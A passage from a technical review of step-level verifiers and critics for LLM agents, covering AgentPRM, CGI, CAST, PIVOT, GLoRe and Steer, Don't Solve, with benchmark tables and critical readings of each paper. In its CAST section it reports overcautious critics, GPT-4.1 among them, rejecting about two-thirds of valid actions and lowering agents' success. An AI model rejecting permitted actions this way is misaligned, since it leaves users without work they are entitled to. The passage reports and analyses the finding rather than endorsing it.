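Other methods try to avoid step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model judges every step and then the outcome, but is rewarded only for judging the outcome correctly. Its step judgments still improve, presumably because checking the steps helps it predict the outcome. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) scores steps with fixed, rule-based checks that need neither a reference answer nor a model as judge, but so far it has done so only on short tasks.

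### From scores to better actions

The harness uses AgentPRM's scores to guide search. In beam search, it keeps several partial trajectories, samples several next actions for each, and retains the highest-scoring ones. In the widest setting, it keeps eight trajectories and samples eight actions for each, so it compares 64 candidates at every step. In best-of-N sampling, which is simpler, the agent makes N complete attempts and the harness keeps the one whose final step scores highest.

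The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. The WebShop and TextCraft figures are success rates, and the BabyAI figures are average rewards. TextCraft is a text game about crafting Minecraft items. The process value model is a simpler step scorer that assigns each attempt's final reward to its individual steps.

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on expert trajectories, one attempt | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
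| Agent trained on its own successes, one attempt | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |
| Outcome reward model, 8×8 search | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Process value model, 8×8 search | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM, 2×2 search | 61.0 | 84.4 | 47.4 |
| AgentPRM, 8×8 search | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The first two rows use far less computation, so AgentPRM's own contribution is clearer when scorers are compared at the same search width. In that comparison, AgentPRM leads by about 20 points on WebShop and 12 on TextCraft, but by less than one point on BabyAI. Each test set has only 90 to 100 tasks.

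With an even smaller agent of 0.5 billion parameters, the outcome reward model's WebShop score fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the search grew from 2×2 to 8×8. Xi and colleagues mention false positives as a possible cause. A wider search offers more chances to find an action that the reward model wrongly scores highly. AgentPRM kept improving with more search, although on TextCraft its best result with the small agent only equalled a single attempt by the agent trained on its own successes.

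Beam search is also poorly suited to irreversible actions. The harness can score an action before running it, but it then has to run every branch it keeps. Eight parallel shopping sessions that are harmless in a simulator could place eight orders in a real shop.

### Critique-Guided Improvement: a rating and a revision

Search can't help if every action that the agent proposes is bad. In Critique-Guided Improvement (CGI), Yang and colleagues add a written revision, which can introduce an action that the agent hadn't considered. At each step:

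1. The agent proposes five candidate actions.
2. The critic assesses each one on its contribution to the task, its feasibility and its efficiency.
3. The critic gives the candidate an overall grade, from "Excellent" to "Very Poor", and suggests a revision.
4. The agent reads the critiques and writes the action that the harness will run.

GPT-4o wrote the critiques used to train the critic. It could see an expert's complete solution to each task but was told not to mention it. Yang and colleagues kept only critiques from runs that ended with full reward, and trained Llama-3-8B on about 32,000 of them to produce similar critiques without seeing the expert's solution. In one training example, an agent searches for a T-shirt in size "XXL" with a price "under 50". The critique grades the search as good but advises "xx-large" and "price < 50.00", to match the format of the request.

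The next table gives average scores over WebShop, SciWorld and TextCraft. The agent is again Llama-3-8B, either as released or after training on expert trajectories. DGAP is a scalar verifier that scores how closely an action matches an expert's.

| Feedback at each step | Agent as released | Agent trained on expert trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.65 | 51.66 |
| DGAP scores | 23.64 | 56.08 |
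| Self-critique | 10.19 | 34.13 |
| GPT-4o as critic | 32.28 | 54.04 |
| Trained 8B critic | 61.44 | 62.21 |

With either agent, the trained critic did better than GPT-4o, a much stronger general model. On WebShop, GPT-4o's critiques lowered the trained agent's score from 76.12 to 55.65, and self-critique lowered it to 50.18. But the small critic had learned from thousands of examples in these same environments, and GPT-4o had not. The result therefore favours a specialist critic over a general one, but is weak evidence about whether small critics are good in general.

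DGAP is the fairer comparison because it also learned from expert behaviour. When the agent is weak, the written critiques do much better than DGAP's scores, which is expected if the agent rarely proposes a good action. With the trained agent, the two methods tie on TextCraft and are within a point of each other on WebShop. The critic's remaining lead comes from SciWorld, where it reaches 55.94 and DGAP reaches 38.26. However, Yang and colleagues report taking 350 training simulations from the SciWorld test set. If any of these are among the 200 evaluation tasks, the critic had an unfair advantage in the only environment where the two methods differ substantially with the trained agent.

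### Why the agent has to learn to use critiques

When both agents used the trained critic, the one trained on expert trajectories scored less than one point higher than the one that wasn't. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on expert trajectories made the agent better at acting alone but worse at using advice. This is plausible because those trajectories contain no critiques, so the agent practises choosing actions without them.

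Their remedy is to let the agent work with the critic, keep the runs that earn full reward, and train on those runs together with the critiques and the actions that followed. They repeat this three times, each time starting from the original model. The final agent, working with its critic, averages 74.20, compared with 58.21 after three rounds of similar training without critiques. When Yang and colleagues left out the pairs of critiques and actions in the first round, the average fell from 68.50 to 50.37, a larger drop than from leaving out any other kind of data.

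CGI helps most on longer tasks. On SciWorld, it scores 78.43, compared with 41.42 for training without critiques, but on WebShop it scores two points lower. It also costs more to run, because each action requires five proposals, a critique of each and a final rewrite. The agent revises its actions most often in the first fifth of a trajectory, so a harness could perhaps save money by calling the critic only early on.

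### CAST: a verdict before the action runs

*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic for customer-service agents, which can do lasting harm with one wrong refund or exchange. The critic reads the conversation so far, the company's rules, the available tools and the proposed action, then writes a rationale and a yes-or-no verdict. If it rejects the action, the agent gets the rationale and tries again before anything happens to the customer's order.

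They begin with five attempts by Qwen3-32B at each of 500 retail tasks. A group of prompted models then annotates every action. One extracts the relevant rules and another lists suitable tools. Three more check for a broken rule, a wrong tool, and an invented or missing detail in the tool request. An action counts as valid only if it passes all three checks, and a final model combines the findings into a rationale. The annotators are given privileged information, such as the list of actions the task requires, but they must judge each action by the information available to the agent at the time. A 4-billion or 8-billion-parameter model then learns to write the same rationales without the privileged information.

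Saeidi and colleagues describe this as converting sparse outcomes into supervision for single actions, but most of the detail in that supervision comes from the annotators and their extra information. The outcome of a run matters mainly later, when the trained critic supervises new attempts by Qwen3-32B and only the successful ones are used to train a smaller agent.

In one case, the critic prevents a premature exchange. A customer wants to exchange a camera for the one with the most zoom and pay the $170.68 difference through PayPal. Qwen3-8B, working alone, requests the exchange on the customer's credit card before asking for confirmation, and then can't change the payment method. It fails this task in all four trials. In a run with the critic, the agent also tries to make the exchange too early, but the critic rejects the action because the customer hasn't confirmed it. The agent then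 asks, and the customer agrees and chooses PayPal. The critic can still miss errors. In another task, the agent swaps the item numbers of two grills, and the critic approves the request as accurate.

### CAST over repeated trials

A shop needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time, so Saeidi and colleagues report pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of a task all succeed. With n recorded runs of a task, c of them successful, the estimate is

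pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in three of four runs has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^4 of zero.

The table shows Qwen3-32B with different critics, averaged over retail, airline, telecom and telehealth tasks.

| Critic | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 6.0% |
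| Qwen3-235B | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| CAST critic, 4B | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| CAST critic, 8B | 30.4% | 19.5% |

All three untrained critics made the agent worse, mainly because they rejected too many actions. Saeidi and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-4.1 rejected about two-thirds of the valid actions it reviewed. The trained critics rejected 15% to 18%. Even a 15% rate adds up over a long conversation. If rejections were independent, an agent would get through 20 valid actions without a rejection only about 4% of the time.

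The evidence that the trained critics improve reliability is weaker than the averages suggest. With the 4B critic, pass^4 rose from 6% to 25% on telehealth, which has only 20 tasks, but fell slightly on average across the other three domains. Without any critic, Qwen3-32B also did much better when it called tools through its built-in function-calling format instead of a text prompt. Its published scores in that format average 31.7% for pass^1 and 19.2% for pass^4, about the same as with the 8B critic. The results with the 8B critic are also identical in every domain whether the agent is Qwen3-32B or the much smaller agent that Saeidi and colleagues trained, so at least one set is probably an error.

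The critic seems to help more in training, at least on retail tasks. Without the critic at run time, the trained 4B agent reached a pass^4 of 16.5%, compared with 12.2% for an agent of the same size that learned from successful runs without critiques and 6.1% for the original model. Adding the critic at run time raised the trained agent's pass^1 from 26.1% to 28.3% but lowered its pass^4 to 9.6%. On airline tasks, which weren't in the training data, the trained agent's pass^4 was 12%, half that of the original model.

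### Sound steps in a failed plan

Saeidi and colleagues acknowledge that CAST checks the current action and doesn't model its later consequences. Every action can therefore pass its check even though the plan fails, as with the flight and hotel that together exceeded the $1,000 budget.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that follows a verifier's local scores can lose all reward with its first action. For any verifier that scores action a above action b, there is a task in which a leads to zero reward and b leads to an arbitrarily large one. Beam search doesn't remove the problem, because for any fixed number of branches there is a task in which the search immediately discards the best route. Looking just one step ahead can solve some tasks on which every method that relies only on local scores fails.

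By design, the proofs assume nothing about what the scores mean, so they apply fully to a verifier that scores an action on whether it looks sensible now. AgentPRM instead estimates eventual success, and an exact estimate would already give the first step toward the dead end a low score. Its weakness is practical, because it has to learn accurate forecasts from limited data, and forecasting is hardest early in a long task.

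General-purpose models still struggle to judge individual steps. The best of the 20 that Fan and colleagues tested, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but located the first error in only 65.8% of trajectories. The two strongest open and closed models did worst on neutral, exploratory steps, whose value often becomes clear only later. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on choices between a correct action and a plausible wrong one, and found that models trained specifically for tool use showed promise.

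Judging individual steps can still add to a judgment of the whole trajectory. Fan and colleagues had models choose the best of eight attempts at questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode picked a correct attempt 56.6% of the time when it judged only outcomes, 54.7% when it used the share of good steps, and 64.2% when it filtered by outcome first and then compared steps. The combined method helped only when an uncorrected mistake also counted against the later steps that depended on it, and its accuracy fell to 50.9% when the model judged each step independently. The percentages all fit a set of 53 questions, so the gain from 56.6% to 64.2% is probably four questions.

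## GLoRe, PIVOT and later systems: step checks combined with a review of the whole

Fan and colleagues combined step and outcome judgments to choose among finished attempts, but a system can also use both to revise a single attempt. Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) made an early direct comparison in *GLoRe* between repairing a solution from one step onward and rewriting it as a whole. They tested Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on school-level math word problems. Those models are much weaker than current ones, and the problems involve no tools or irreversible actions.

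### GLoRe: when, where and how to revise

GLoRe treats revision as three decisions. An outcome reward model decides when to revise, by predicting whether a draft's final answer is right.

The second decision is where the draft first goes wrong. The outcome model can score partial solutions, but it was trained on one student model's attempts, so its score reflects that student's chance of finishing correctly. If the student nearly always fails at division, a division problem gets a low score before any steps are written. Havrilla and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge steps. To avoid needing human step labels, they ran eight continuations from each step and applied the lenient one-success rule described earlier. Here the rule's labels matched hand labels on 94% of 257 steps. With the 13B model, the step model judged 81% of steps correctly and the outcome model 73%. The outcome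 model was better on final answers, at 85% against 80%, so GLoRe uses both.

The last decision is how to revise. A global refiner takes the question and the draft and writes a new solution, and it can change the approach. A local refiner also gets a marker in front of the first step that the step model flags as wrong. It keeps everything before the marker and rewrites the rest. Neither refiner receives a written critique, so GLoRe compares only two scopes of revision.

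On drafts that the 13B student got wrong, global revision fixed 28.1% and local revision 28.3%. Together they fixed 41.2%, so each fixed about 13% that the other didn't. In one of the paper's examples, every step is valid until the student has to divide by a fraction, which it does badly. The local refiner must attempt the same division, while the global refiner can choose a route without it. In another example, the draft contains a simple slip near the end, which the local refiner corrects, but the global refiner has to redo the whole solution.

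The refiners were much worse at recognising drafts that needed no revision. Applying global revision to every draft raised accuracy by at most one point and lowered it for the 7B model. When the outcome model chose from the draft and its two revisions, the 13B system's accuracy rose from 53% to 65%. A perfect choice would have given about 72%. Choosing the best of three fresh samples was about 8 points worse on these problems, but much more competitive on an easier set.

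### PIVOT: checks during the run and before the answer

Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, applied a similar division to agents that use tools. In the default version, four prompts guide a single run:

1. PLAN: before using any tool, the agent writes down the goal, the information it needs, the dependencies between steps and what to do if a step fails.
2. INSPECT: after every three rounds of tool calls, the agent compares the results with its plan and decides whether to change the remaining steps.
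3. EVOLVE: when a tool call fails, the agent diagnoses the failure and names a completely different approach. The harness allows this three times per task.
4. VERIFY: before answering, the agent rereads the request, lists every requirement, marks each as satisfied or not, and fixes what it can.

The formal description is more ambitious than these prompts. In it, INSPECT works backward from a violated requirement to the first step where execution departed from the plan,

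i* = min{ i : D(τ<ᵢ, τ̂<ᵢ) ≥ T }

where τ is the plan, τ̂ is what the agent actually did, D measures the difference between them and T is a threshold. EVOLVE keeps the steps before i* and rewrites the later ones, and the system accepts the new version only if it judges it better. In practice, the model's reading of the trajectory takes the place of D, and the default INSPECT prompt never asks for the earliest error. Some of the paper's own examples also describe an agent that rebuilt its plan from scratch after the final check. Since the same model fills every role, the default version is a form of self-critique.

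The table shows scores on the travel half of DeepPlanning, the benchmark with local and global constraints. ReAct is a plain agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls. In the oracle version, the agent receives feedback from the benchmark's evaluator on which requirements it has not met, but not on how to meet them.

| Method | Qwen3-235B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
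|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.3 | 35.2 | 53.1 | 62.9 | 86.0 |
| PIVOT | 39.8 | 53.7 | 59.8 | 76.5 | 89.3 |
| PIVOT without INSPECT | 29.4 | 50.2 | 58.9 | 71.5 | 87.9 |
| PIVOT without VERIFY | 18.8 | 44.7 | 52.0 | 60.6 | 76.4 |
| PIVOT with oracle | 39.9 | 57.3 | 67.1 | 82.7 | 96.2 |

Removing INSPECT lowers scores by 4.2 points on average, and removing VERIFY lowers them by 13.3. Without VERIFY, four of the five models do worse than the plain agent, so planning and local repair were often harmful unless a final check followed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the stages work as one tightly coupled loop. However, they don't test the plain agent with only VERIFY added, and that one prompt could account for much of the gain.

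The paper's analysis of failures suggests why a final check helps. In 27 of 112 failed travel-planning attempts, a rule-based check found a conflict with the user's requests or the tool results. In all 27, the agent had retrieved the correct value, and the error first appeared when it assembled the itinerary. Models with an extended thinking mode did almost none of their thinking at that point, and a larger thinking budget did not consistently improve results. VERIFY makes the model reason just before it answers.

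In one example, an agent planned a four-day trip to Beijing with a return flight that landed at 10:10, although the user wanted to arrive between 11:00 and 15:00. It also chose the same restaurant on two different days. A check on the flight alone could find the first mistake, but finding the second requires comparing the days. VERIFY caught both, and the plan's score rose from 0.250 to 0.938.

On DeepPlanning's shopping tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded 50.8% of the time as a plain agent, 55.8% with PIVOT and 98.3% with the oracle version. The agent could evidently fix nearly every violation it knew about, but it often failed to notice violations by itself, a weakness GLoRe's refiners shared. The oracle version also makes extra correction passes, so better information may not explain the whole gap. On GAIA, default PIVOT gained only 1 to 8 points over the plain agent. The agent typically failed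 there because it had never found the evidence it needed, which a review of its record can't supply.

### Stellar Colosseum: a proof read as one argument

A long proof can fail as a whole even when every section passes its own check. *Stellar Colosseum* addresses this with two levels of review. The system first divides the proof into sections and records how they depend on each other. A local reviewer checks each section against its assigned task and the earlier sections it uses. If the reviewer finds a defect, the system reruns only that section, with the failed version and the criticism in the prompt.

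The global verifier then reads the original problem and the complete proof, with the local reviews as background. It looks for an earlier result used under the wrong assumptions, a definition that changes between sections, a missing case, or a conclusion that doesn't match the original problem. It also checks whether a claim that passed local review only conditionally is later treated as established. It must read to the end even after finding a fatal gap, and it must not treat local approval as proof. The verdict draws on several independent reviews but isn't decided by vote, because one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof.

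On TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorem-proving tasks from theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30.3% alone and 54.0% inside the system. The gain also reflects parallel exploration, many candidate proofs and much more computation, and no ablation isolates the global verifier's contribution.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in choosing between two proofs of each theorem, one each from runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each run solved about 55% of the tasks. Using the first run's internal verifier to choose raised accuracy to 64.7%, while using eight fresh critiques by Gemini 3.7 Flash raised it to 71.0%. Perfect choices would have reached 77.3%. The internal verifier therefore helps identify correct proofs, but how much a proof improves when the verifier sends it back has not been measured.

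### A taxonomy agent with a "global critic"

Limniatis, Schaarmann and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a final review in *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents*. Their agent, TIGA, arranges a fixed list of terms in a tree under a given root concept, such as "meat". It adds or removes terms through tool calls and writes its own organising rules as it goes. The tools provide local feedback without a second model. If the agent tries to place a term under a parent that doesn't exist, the tool returns an error and the agent can correct the mistake immediately.

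Once the agent has placed every term, a component the paper calls a global critic reads the tree, the original list, the agent's rules and the log of tool calls. It returns PASS or REVISION with an explanation. After a REVISION, the agent reconsiders the terms in question, for at most three rounds. The critic can find problems that no single tool call reveals, such as a branch deeper than the rules allow or a group of terms that don't belong together.

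But the critic tests the tree against rules that the agent wrote, so a bad rule can mislead both the agent and the critic. In one run, the agent decided to exclude processes from the tree because it came across the term "sausage making". If that term was on the list, the new rule contradicts the task, which requires every listed term to appear.

Limniatis and colleagues scored the parent–child links with F1, which combines the share of the agent's links that are right with the share of the true links it found. On WordNet trees, which average about 20 terms, the critic raised this score from 66.9% to 74.3%. On TExEval-2, whose trees average about 94, it fell from 64.6% to 63.8%, which is within the variation between runs. The proposed explanation is that three rounds were usually enough for the small trees but left repairs to the large ones unfinished. That is plausible, but the experiment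 didn't test a higher limit on rounds.

### Which errors each level catches

*MobileUse* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) separates the levels of review most explicitly, in an agent that operates a phone. One reviewer compares the screen before and after an action and catches mistakes such as opening the wrong app. It runs only when the agent's confidence in the action is low, because it can be wrong and mislead the agent. Another reads the last few steps when actions or screens repeat, or when errors accumulate, and catches loops and gradual drift from the task.

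The Global Reflector runs when the agent declares the task finished. It reads the full list of actions and the latest screenshots, and sends the agent back to work if part of the request is unfinished. The whole system completed 62.9% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone-app benchmark, but that figure doesn't show how much the Global Reflector contributed.

A review of the whole is most clearly useful for omissions, because a forgotten subgoal leaves no faulty action for a step check to reject. It also suits budget overruns, repeated restaurants and mismatched sections of a proof, where each part is acceptable alone but the parts do not fit together. A step check is better for a wrong tap or an invalid tool call because it can catch the error sooner.

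### Repairing a step or making a new plan

After finding an error, a system must still decide how much of the work to discard. In *Stellar Colosseum*, the system revises a rejected proof if its central strategy still looks viable, and returns to exploration if the verifier's findings undermine that strategy. The next round receives the rejected draft and the objections to it, so a new strategy doesn't start from nothing. An earlier check, which decides whether a strategy is ready to become a proof, uses a more precise test. It classes a problem as major if solving it could change the route, the intermediate target or the core mechanism, or if it has no clear fix. A prompt in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) leaves more to the model's judgment. The model assesses whether the old plan is salvageable, and the agent can either start over or continue from its last successful action.

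Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, turns the choice into a comparison of costs. In slightly simplified notation, repair beats a new plan when

(c_P − c_R) − Δ + σ(D_P − D_R) > 0

where c_P and c_R are the costs of replanning and repairing, Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one, D_P and D_R count the changes each would make, and σ is the cost per change. Suppose replanning a trip costs $30 in computing and delay, repair costs $10, and the repaired trip is worth $40 less to the traveller. If changes are free, a new plan wins by $20. If each changed booking costs $15, and replanning changes four bookings while repair changes one, repair wins by $25. When neither option is worth as much as stopping or handing the task to a person, the agent should abandon the goal.

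In this model, repair becomes less attractive as a broken step affects more of the plan, and how much it affects depends on the plan's structure. If each of ten steps relies on the one before, a random broken step forces the agent to recheck 5.5 steps on average, including the broken one. If the same ten steps form five separate pairs, the average is 1.5. The agent should therefore switch to a new plan sooner when its steps form a single chain. Tewari's numerical tests confirm the mathematics but don't involve running agents.

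Counting damaged steps misses cases like the fraction problem in GLoRe, where every step so far is valid and the model still can't finish by that route. Havrilla and colleagues also describe a version of local revision that marks the step from which this particular model has the best chance of success, even if no error follows it. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) trains an agent on a related comparison. The agent abandons a branch of its work, returns to an earlier state, writes down what it learned and tries again. The reward for that reflection is

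r = v⁺ − v⁻

where v⁺ is the progress of the new branch and v⁻ that of the abandoned one, both from the same restored state. A useful reflection can thus earn a reward even if the task later fails.

The PIVOT experiments suggest that repairing a plan works better than starting again when much of the work is sound. When both approaches used the same diagnosis, repairing the existing travel plan scored 5.6 points higher than planning again from the original request. Zhang and colleagues also examined SE-Agent, a method that revises and recombines whole trajectories. Its critic could flag a poor flight and prompt a rewrite that lost planned attractions or disrupted meal times. As the underlying model improved, the share of the critic's objections that were justified fell from 99% to 49%. With Opus 4.6, SE-Agent produced 95 corrections to work that needed none, and 40 of them lowered the score.

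## Steer, Don't Solve: a small critic that guides coding agents

In PIVOT, the agent reviews its own work. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, give that job to a separate, much smaller model and instruct it to leave the solution to the agent. They reason that a coding agent has to plan and also get every command right, and that training for both may leave the planning weak, whereas a small model could learn just the planning. The agent's parameters stay fixed, so the same critic can work with many agents, including ones whose parameters the critic's developers can't access.

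The experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent reads the report, edits the code and submits a patch, and hidden tests check that the patch fixes the problem and breaks nothing else. All agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that, according to SWE-bench, offers only a command line and a simple agent loop. Each run could last up to 150 steps.

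### What the critic reads and writes

Every 5 or 10 steps, the critic reads the task, the trajectory so far and its earlier advice, and checks for 12 kinds of error. Some concern the task, such as ignoring a requirement, repeating finished steps or not noticing that the work is done. Others concern reasoning, such as misunderstanding the bug or inventing a tool's output. The rest concern the course of the run, such as drifting from the goal or checking the work too little.

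For each error it finds, the critic writes one sentence of evidence and one on how to recover. It then rates the run as on track, needing correction or needing critical intervention, and ends with one or two sentences of overall guidance. The harness appends the feedback to the agent's context.

The prompt forbids the critic from giving code, commands or hints about where in the code to look. If the agent's approach seems wrong, the critic may say so but must not propose another. It should also treat the agent as competent and choose "on track" unless there is clear evidence of a problem, because needless advice can make an agent second-guess itself and loop. After step 100, the critic is also given the number of steps used and an instruction to favour submitting.

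The critic doesn't always get the full trajectory. If the trajectory is too long for the critic's context, the harness drops steps from the middle and keeps the opening instructions, the task and the most recent steps. Training examples had a limit of 32,768 tokens, and longer ones lost their oldest steps and advice first. Late in a long run, the critic may be missing the early decision that sent the agent the wrong way.

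### Learning from Opus's critiques

To collect training examples, Gandhi and colleagues ran two agents, CWM-32B and Qwen3-Next, on 500 tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a critique every five steps. The tasks came from the same software projects as SWE-bench Verified but didn't overlap with its 500 problems. They then trained two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate the critiques by raising the probability of each token Opus wrote, given the trajectory up to that point. They kept critiques from failed runs because they think a run's success depends more on the agent than on the critic.

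After this stage, the small critic was fairly good at identifying errors but much worse than Opus at giving advice. In a sample of 132 critiques, a judge model from another developer rated 67% of Opus's advice as correct and specific, compared with 29% of the small critic's. It rated 53% of the small critic's advice as broadly right but too vague, and found that 18% recommended the wrong steps.

The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is meant to close that gap. The critic writes ten critiques of the same trajectory, and Opus picks the best and the worst based on correctness and clarity. A critique is correct if its guidance addresses any serious error and helps with the task, and clear if its guidance is neither ambiguous nor too vague. Gandhi and colleagues keep a pair only if the best critique meets both criteria and the worst fails at least one.

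The training then makes the preferred critique more likely relative to the rejected one, with both changes measured against a fixed copy of the critic from the end of the first stage. If the preferred critique becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the relative gain is a factor of four. The objective rewards a larger factor, with diminishing returns. Only the 4B critic went through this stage, because computing resources were limited.

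### Results with six agents

The table gives the share of the 500 tasks that each agent solved.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | 4B, imitation | 4B, imitation and DPO | 8B, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 11.4% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
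| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 27.6% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

The best trained critic for each agent added between 5.6 and 16.0 points, and all six gains are statistically significant. The gains are slightly inflated, because Gandhi and colleagues tested critiques every 5 and every 10 steps and report the better result for each combination of agent and critic. The scores for agents without a critic were not selected from two results in this way.

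The largest gain came partly from getting the agent to submit a patch at all. GLM-4.7-Flash did so in only 36.0% of its runs without a critic, but in 83.4% with the 8B critic. The success rate among submitted patches fell from 60% to 45%. A plain reminder to submit might have achieved some of the gain, and even the untrained 4B critic added 8.2 points.

GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini are better tests of steering because they already submitted in more than 95% of runs without a critic. With the fully trained 4B critic, GPT-OSS-120B edited at least one of the files changed in the reference solution in 75.8% of runs, up from 57.4%. Its solve rate also rose by 14.4 percentage points, so the critic evidently helped it find the right part of the code.

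The untrained 4B critic had the opposite effect on the same agent. With it, GPT-OSS-120B submitted a patch in every run but edited a relevant file in only 46.6% of them, and its success rate fell from 20.4% to 16.8%, a net loss of 18 tasks. Under the paper's reporting rule, this result is from the better of the two frequencies.

The paper examines the untrained 8B critic more closely, and its faults may also explain the 4B result. Only 43.4% of its outputs followed the required format, and 19.3% contained invented commands. When it reported an error, the error was nearly always too little checking, and it told the agent to run a test script. In one Django task, the agent had never set up such a test, and it later submitted a corrupted file. After imitation training, 85.8% of outputs followed the format and none contained invented commands. However, in an earlier version of the experiments,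 the untrained 8B critic used a different prompt that allowed detailed advice, so part of the improvement may come from the prompt.

The trained critics were cheap to use. With the 8B critic, the two Qwen agents cost $0.03 to $0.04 per task, including the critic, compared with $0.17 to $0.27 when Opus gave the high-level advice. Qwen3-Next cost $0.08 without any critic, and adding a critic cut that by more than half because the agent needed fewer steps. For GPT-OSS-20B, the cost fell from $0.07 to $0.03.

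The critics learned only from Python tasks. On 300 tasks in other languages, the 8B critic raised Qwen3-Next from 9.7% to 11.7% and Qwen3-32B from 1.3% to 3.3%. Each gain is only about six tasks, so this is thin evidence that the skill transfers. (The paper's introduction gives larger gains, of 2.6 to 3.6 points, which don't match its own table.)

### Recoveries and disruptions

A net gain can hide many tasks that the agent would have solved without help. The paper's significance test depends only on how many tasks changed from failure to success and how many changed the other way. The published p-values and net gains therefore imply both numbers for the best critic with each agent:

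| Agent | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 40 of 456 (9%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 45 of 400 (11%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 of 485 (14%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 97 of 392 (25%) | 17 of 108 (16%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87 of 398 (22%) | 15 of 102 (15%) |
| o3-mini | 66 of 405 (16%) | 14 of 95 (15%) |

Over all six agents, the recovery rate is 16% and the disruption rate 17%. The critics recovered many more tasks than they lost because the unguided agents failed more than five times as often as they succeeded. The critics didn't cause every loss, since some results would probably change between two unguided runs. Gandhi and colleagues reduced this noise by setting the temperature to zero and starting each guided run with the same first 5 or 10 steps as the unguided one.

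### Advice that worked and advice that the agent ignored

Two of the paper's examples show the trained critic at its best. In one, the agent kept using a text-editing command that inserted another copy of the same method each time. At step 10 the critic identified the repetition and the unsuitable tool, and advised rewriting the file another way. The agent submitted a correct patch ten steps later. In the other, the agent couldn't run any code because a software package was missing. The critic advised it to work around the import or just read the source, and the agent solved the task within five steps.

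The trained critic's advice is only loosely "high-level". In the second example, the critic named the file and line where it thought the key problem was, which the prompt for high-level advice forbids. In the first, it proposed a different method, which the prompt doesn't allow either. Preference training may make the advice more specific, because it penalises guidance that is too vague.

An earlier version of the paper describes a serious failure with CWM-32B as the agent. With the trained critic, the share of runs stuck in a loop rose from 13.6% to 31.0%, the average run grew from 42 to 72 steps, and the number of tasks that ended with a patch fell from 433 to 350. A model-assisted analysis attributed 78% of the stuck runs to the critic. In the most common pattern, the critic identified the loop and gave the right advice, then repeated nearly the same advice at every intervention after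 the agent had stopped acting on it. In one Django task, it intervened 13 times.

The critic had its earlier advice in its context, so it had the information to suggest something else. But imitation training rewards the critic only for matching Opus's text, regardless of what the agent does next. An alternative is to train the critic on whether the agent completes the task.

### When the critic writes the patch

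Gandhi and colleagues also used Opus itself as the critic, with either the high-level prompt or one that allowed detailed advice, including code.

| Agent | No critic | Opus, high-level advice | Opus, detailed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 26.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 38.2% | 48.0% |

When the critic gives detailed advice, much of the submitted code comes directly from it, so the advantage of detailed advice is less clear than it looks. On a subset of 50 tasks with critiques every five steps, the critic supplied an average of 32% of the lines in the submitted patch under the detailed prompt, and more than 30% in 23 tasks. Under the high-level prompt, the average was 1%, and only one task exceeded 30%. With critiques every ten steps, the share exceeded 30% in 10 of 49 tasks under the detailed prompt and in none of 49 under the high-level prompt.

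Gandhi and colleagues call this backseat driving. In one Django task, Opus wrote out the faulty function and its corrected version at step 6. The agent copied the correction into its patch over the next three messages, and the patch passed. In another task, from the documentation tool Sphinx, Opus suggested that the agent might modify existing classes or need a new one. The agent added a class, wrote 46 lines around it and failed. The reference solution has no such class. Detailed advice seems to work when the critic commits to a correct patch, but when the critic offers a choice, the result depends again on the agent's own judgment.

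Opus can solve most of these problems by itself. It solved 78.2% in the same harness, at $1.22 per task, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a public leaderboard. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, gives 75.6% from the benchmark's official leaderboard. Qwen3-32B with detailed advice from Opus solved 40.6%, at about $0.34 per task, which is cheaper than using Opus alone but much less reliable. The result is also weak evidence about supervision, because the critic often does the work that the experiment credits to the agent.

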